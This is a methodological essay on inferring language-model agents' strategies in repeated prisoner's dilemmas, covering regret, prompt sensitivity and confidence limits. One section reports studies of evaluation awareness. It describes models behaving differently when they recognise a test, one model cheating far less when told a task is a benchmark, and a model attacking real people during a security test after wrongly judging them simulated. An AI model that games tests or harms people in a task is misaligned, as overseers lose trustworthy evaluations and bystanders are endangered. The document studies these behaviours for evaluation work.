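Some EWA players are certain to have low regret. With δ = φ = 1 and ρ = 0, the player totals what each action would have earned and is more likely to choose the action with the higher total. This is the weighted majority algorithm, which Nekipelov and colleagues give as an example of a low-regret learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, if λ is 1 and both attractions start at 0, the player's total expected regret stays below 2 points however long the game lasts. A reinforcement learner that has settled into cooperation with tit-for-tat has a regret of 2 points in every round. Low regret would therefore be evidence that a player is not that reinforcement learner, but it would not distinguish the weighted majority player from one that always defects.

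Calculating regret requires no model of the agent's rule, so it avoids the misspecification that made EWA estimates for tit-for-tat depend on the opponent. But regret also depends on the opponent. Against opponents that cooperate at random 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, tit-for-tat has an average regret of 1.71, 0.75 and 0.11 points a round, respectively. With a threshold of 0.2, tit-for-tat would fail the regret test against the first two opponents and pass it against the third, although it follows the same rule against all three.

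## Whether the inferred rule holds outside the test

An evaluator fits a rule to an agent's moves in test games, but usually wants to know what the agent will do elsewhere. The agent may act differently elsewhere because some detail of its prompt has changed, or because it recognised the games as a test. It may also have chosen its moves by a process that matches the fitted rule only in the test games.

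### Small changes to the prompt

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes to the prompt affect play. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, 30 times in each condition. Its opponent either was a copy with the same prompt or played by one of four fixed rules. Every prompt told the model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, with this persona written as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. The researchers also varied the format of the list of earlier rounds and the framing of the game, for example by calling the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit".

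When two copies played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less than those with the paragraph. In Ye and colleagues' larger October study, cooperation fell 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 62 to 88 points). The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced between copies.

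| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The 6.2 for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant, but neither the 9.0 nor the 13.8 for Gemini is, presumably because Gemini's games varied more from run to run. An evaluator who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the persona's format hardly matters.

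Part of the large shift between copies comes from retaliation. Suppose two players follow grim trigger, but each defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. Over ten rounds, each cooperates about 91 per cent of the time. If the error rate rises to 5 per cent, cooperation falls to about 62 per cent, because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Against a steady cooperator, the same change lowers cooperation only from 99 to 95 per cent. Ye and colleagues found this amplification in three of the four models. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the fixed opponents and 75 points between copies.

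The rule itself also changed between the table and the paragraph. Against a steady cooperator, a player earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so two players' average earnings can differ by at most 2 points a round. In the May audit, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.00 points more a round with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. An evaluator would have inferred "always defect" from the table record, but the paragraph record would have fitted always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well.

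The language of the prompt also matters. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) kept the rules and payoffs fixed and classified several models' play into known strategies. Arabic prompts produced the largest share of unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese ones, while English and Chinese prompts more often led to win-stay lose-shift. The paper concludes that language affected play more than the choice of model did, because the languages came in much the same order for every model. But a consistent order doesn't show that language had the larger effect, since the order would be the same if every model defected only slightly more in Arabic and the models differed greatly from one another.

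Some apparent changes of strategy are recording errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release after a check of the raw responses, and warns that reasoning models can silently use up their token allowance before giving a move. In the May audit, an answer that the software could not read after one retry counted as a defection. Unreadable answers cannot explain the difference between table and paragraph, since nearly every answer to the table would have to be unreadable. They could explain a shift of 3 points, and a much larger shift between copies that retaliate. The 2026 paper also found that successive versions of a model did not change steadily in one direction, so an evaluator cannot extrapolate a fitted rule to the next version.

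An evaluator who studies one deployed agent with a fixed prompt needs to test only that prompt. A claim about the underlying model needs more evidence. Ye and colleagues recommend varying the features most likely to affect the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and testing several model families before making claims about language models in general. They accept that every empirical method is sensitive to design choices, but argue that research on simulated agents lacks the routine checks other fields have developed for this.

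### How much a clean record can show

Suppose an evaluator infers that an agent plays tit-for-tat, then watches n more games in which the agent never departs from that rule. If the agent departs in a share p of such games, the probability of seeing no departures is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 games without a departure, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the agent departs in at most 1 per cent of such games. A single departure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent.

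Here n counts only independent games that could have revealed a departure from the rule. Near-identical restarts at temperature 0 therefore do not count separately, and games in which the opponent never defects do not count towards a claim about retaliation.

The limit also applies only to games drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose one in five of the games the agent plays in real use differs from all 300 in some way that affects its choices. The record contains no evidence about those games, so the agent could depart from the rule in every one. The limit for real use is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8 per cent. Ten times as many test games would lower it only to 20.1 per cent.

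### Agents that recognise a test

Test games may differ from real use in that the agent can tell they are tests. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition, stated or internal, that somebody is probably testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it together with external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

Recent measurements suggest that such recognition is common, although they measure different things. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic's figure for the model is 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.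 Anthropic uses a stricter criterion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model counts it only if awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice.

Companies also count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found such statements in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

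None of these figures shows how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's 43 per cent. A model could recognise every test and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, or recognise one in ten and behave quite differently in those.

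*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the behavior of six models at OpenAI in safety tests with their behavior in comparable production decisions, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so an evaluator can't assume that agents always look better when observed.

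They also varied what the models were told about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and production was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. The models' behavior seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for.

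In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. The Fable 5.2 result seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, but the two may agree, because the line's mention of "agent behaviour" also hints at what the benchmark measures. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

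A model's view of its situation can also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Sorting games by whether the agent says they are tests may therefore fail to separate out those in which that belief affected its moves.

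Nobody seems to have measured how a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its play in repeated games. A prompt with a payoff table and numbered rounds closely resembles published experiments, so a capable model could well recognise it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined the internal activity of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as it played prisoner's dilemmas. Words such as "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players" recurred, which they take as a sign that the model recognised an economic game. A model could recognise a game without realising that it is being tested, and an evaluator who knew it had recognised either one still couldn't tell whether it would cooperate more or less as a result.

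### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can measure the effect of a test-like prompt by running the same games under that prompt and an ordinary one, then fitting the rule to each set of games separately and to both together. Suppose the rule has one parameter, the probability of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated. The agent cooperates in 180 of 200 such rounds under the test-like prompt and 160 of 200 under the ordinary one. The separate estimates, 0.9 and 0.8, give log-likelihoods of −65.0 and −100.1, totaling −165.1. The joint estimate of 0.85 gives −169.1. Fitting the sets separately therefore raises the log-likelihood by 4.0 with one extra parameter. If the prompt made no difference, an increase above 1.9 would occur about one time in 20.

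That threshold assumes independent rounds, but rounds in the same game usually affect one another. A safer method is to shuffle the two labels among whole games, refit, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a gain of 4.0. With thousands of games, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the evaluator should also check how well the rule from one setting predicts choices in the other. In this example, the rule from the test-like games gives the agent's choices in the ordinary games a geometric mean probability of 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the rule fitted to those games, which would be a small loss for most purposes.

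The opponent should follow the same script under both prompts, because a change of opponent alone can shift the estimates, as it did for tit-for-tat.

The comparison also needs controls, because the shifts in the robustness audit suggest that adding any sentence to the prompt might change how an agent plays. The evaluator should try several neutral rewordings too, and attribute a difference to evaluation awareness only if it is clearly larger than the differences among the rewordings. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest varying the stated purpose as well, since an agent that thinks a game measures its fairness may play differently from one that thinks it measures skill at earning points.

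The evaluator can also check for a change point, a round at which one rule stops fitting and another starts. In one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe, the model cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. A rule with a constant probability of cooperating has a log-likelihood of −16.3 at best, while a rule that switches after round seven can reach 0. Because the evaluator tries every possible round and keeps the best, the gain has to exceed a higher threshold than if the round had been chosen in advance. The evaluator can estimate that threshold by simulating games from the constant rule and searching them in the same way.

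An agent's moves can change while its rule stays the same. Grim trigger, for example, produces a change point when an opponent first defects. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their own play in response. The evaluator should therefore first fit a rule that responds to history, then look for a point after which its predictions get worse. If that point comes at the same round against every opponent, the cause is more likely to be in the setup, such as a history that has become too long for the space allowed for it in the prompt.

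The most direct check is to predict the agent's behaviour in a setting that isn't labelled as a game. For example, an agent that arranges weekly deliveries with a supplier's agent faces something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each side can keep its promises or break them. The evaluator could first use the fitted rule to predict how often the agent will retaliate after a broken promise, then compare that prediction with what the agent does. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple forecast based on how often the agent usually keeps its promises.

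*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers a way to create such settings before an agent goes into use. The method uses real conversations with a deployed model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. OpenAI has also applied it to agents that use tools. An evaluator could take a record of dealings between two agents, stop it just after one side has broken a promise, and let the agent under study continue from there. Comparing its response with its response to a second version, in which the promise was kept, would show how much was retaliation.

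Outside a laboratory game, the evaluator has no payoff table and would have to estimate what each outcome is worth to the agent, as the economists who studied advertising auctions did. A rule that maps the other side's last move to a probability of cooperating is easier to apply there than EWA because it needs no payoffs, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as cooperation.

### What reasoning and internal activity add

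Wang and colleagues, who searched for rules written as programs, cautioned that a program can predict an agent's moves without being the mechanism that produces them. Two recent studies looked at parts of that mechanism, but neither tested a rule inferred from actions.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had their model play 250 games of 30 rounds each, with 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. They gave it the ten most recent rounds and the 70 per cent chance that the game would continue after each round. They cut off its written reasoning after every sentence and asked what kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do next. They read its answers from the probabilities it gave to each option. The table shows these answers, in per cent, before any reasoning and after all of it.

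| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 27 | 83 |
| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 34 | 94 |
| Random | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

The model's view of its opponent usually settled before its choice did. Against an unconditional cooperator, the view settled at a median of 40 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and the choice at 98 per cent. Against every opponent, changes in the view predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. This supports the idea that the model formed a representation of its opponent and used it. But the order of events does not prove that the view caused the choice, and a multiple-choice question about the opponent's type may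 prompt a classification that the model would not otherwise have made. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed single sentences from the reasoning. In the case they describe in detail, removing a sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the model's later predictions, which is better evidence that such sentences mattered.

Against the random opponent, the model nearly always defected, which is the best reply to an opponent that ignores what the player does. But it identified the opponent as random only about a quarter of the time, and defected because that was its usual choice when uncertain. An evaluator who inferred the model's beliefs from its moves might wrongly conclude that it had recognized its opponent as unresponsive.

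The model had the opposite problem with tit-for-tat. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat can expect 10 points in total, compared with 7.3 for one who always defects. The model still tended to defect, and did so more after reasoning than before. Once both sides had defected for several rounds, the model's ten-round record of a tit-for-tat opponent looked like that of one who always defects. An evaluator has the same problem identifying a rule from a record of actions, but the model could have solved it by cooperating once, which would have revealed the difference a round later. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

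Written reasoning leaves out some of what affects a choice. The researchers also translated activity in the model's inner layers into the words it was disposed to produce. Words about exploitation appeared in these translations in many rounds, and in 74 per cent of those rounds the model wrote none of them. Words about punishment do not reliably indicate that the model had recognised retaliation. They were more common against tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against opponents that always made the same move, but they were most common against the random opponent, which never punishes.

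*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a weaker connection between belief and action. The researchers studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in repeated two-action games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the repeated games, the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer from the history of play. The researchers trained linear probes to estimate these probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it chose. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated estimates, as they were in four of the five comparisons across the three games. But a probe is trained on the correct answers, so its accuracy shows that the information was present in the model's internal activity, not that the model used it.

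To test whether the models used the belief the probe had found, the researchers changed the models' internal activity to represent a different one. This had surprisingly little effect on the models' actions, but beliefs written into the prompt had more. Neither method consistently raised payoffs. The models also often failed to choose the best reply to the belief the probe had found, partly because they favoured whichever action the prompt listed first.

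The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the repeated games that Sobotka and colleagues describe, the prompt asked for only a single letter, while the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied reasoned at length before each move. Writing a belief down may make it influence the choice, which would also explain why beliefs in the prompt had more effect than internal ones. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different models and opponents. Running the same model with and without written reasoning could test it.

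Both studies support including an opponent model in the candidate rules, but neither supports the form used in weighted fictitious play, a standard learning model. Sobotka and colleagues found that the first and most recent observations counted most in the models' internal beliefs. Weighted fictitious play can favour recent rounds or weight all rounds equally, but no decay factor between 0 and 1 favours both ends of the record over the middle. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied classified its opponent as a type and then rarely changed that classification, whereas fictitious play slightly adjusts its estimate of how often the opponent takes each action after every round.

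The bias towards the first action can also distort a fit. Suppose an agent forecasts perfectly but uses its forecast to choose the best reply in only 70 per cent of rounds. In the rest, it plays action A because the prompt lists it first. If A is the best reply half the time, the agent plays the best reply in 85 per cent of rounds overall. Fitting a logit model with no term for position would make the agent look somewhat insensitive to payoffs. Swapping the order of the actions would reveal the bias, as it would for the arms of a bandit.

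The finding about premature conclusions also suggests a test that uses the agent's actions, in a game where the best move depends on the forecast. Suppose both players earn points only if they choose the same action, and the opponent plays A for ten rounds and then B. An agent that counts the opponent's moves over the last ten rounds, giving recent ones at least equal weight, should expect B once it has seen six Bs. If it keeps playing A after that, it may be holding to an earlier conclusion. But a reinforcement learner would also be slow to switch, because B has never earned it any points. The agent's reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, since a forecast of A would point to a fixed belief about the opponent, while a forecast of B would point to a habit that persisted despite the forecast.
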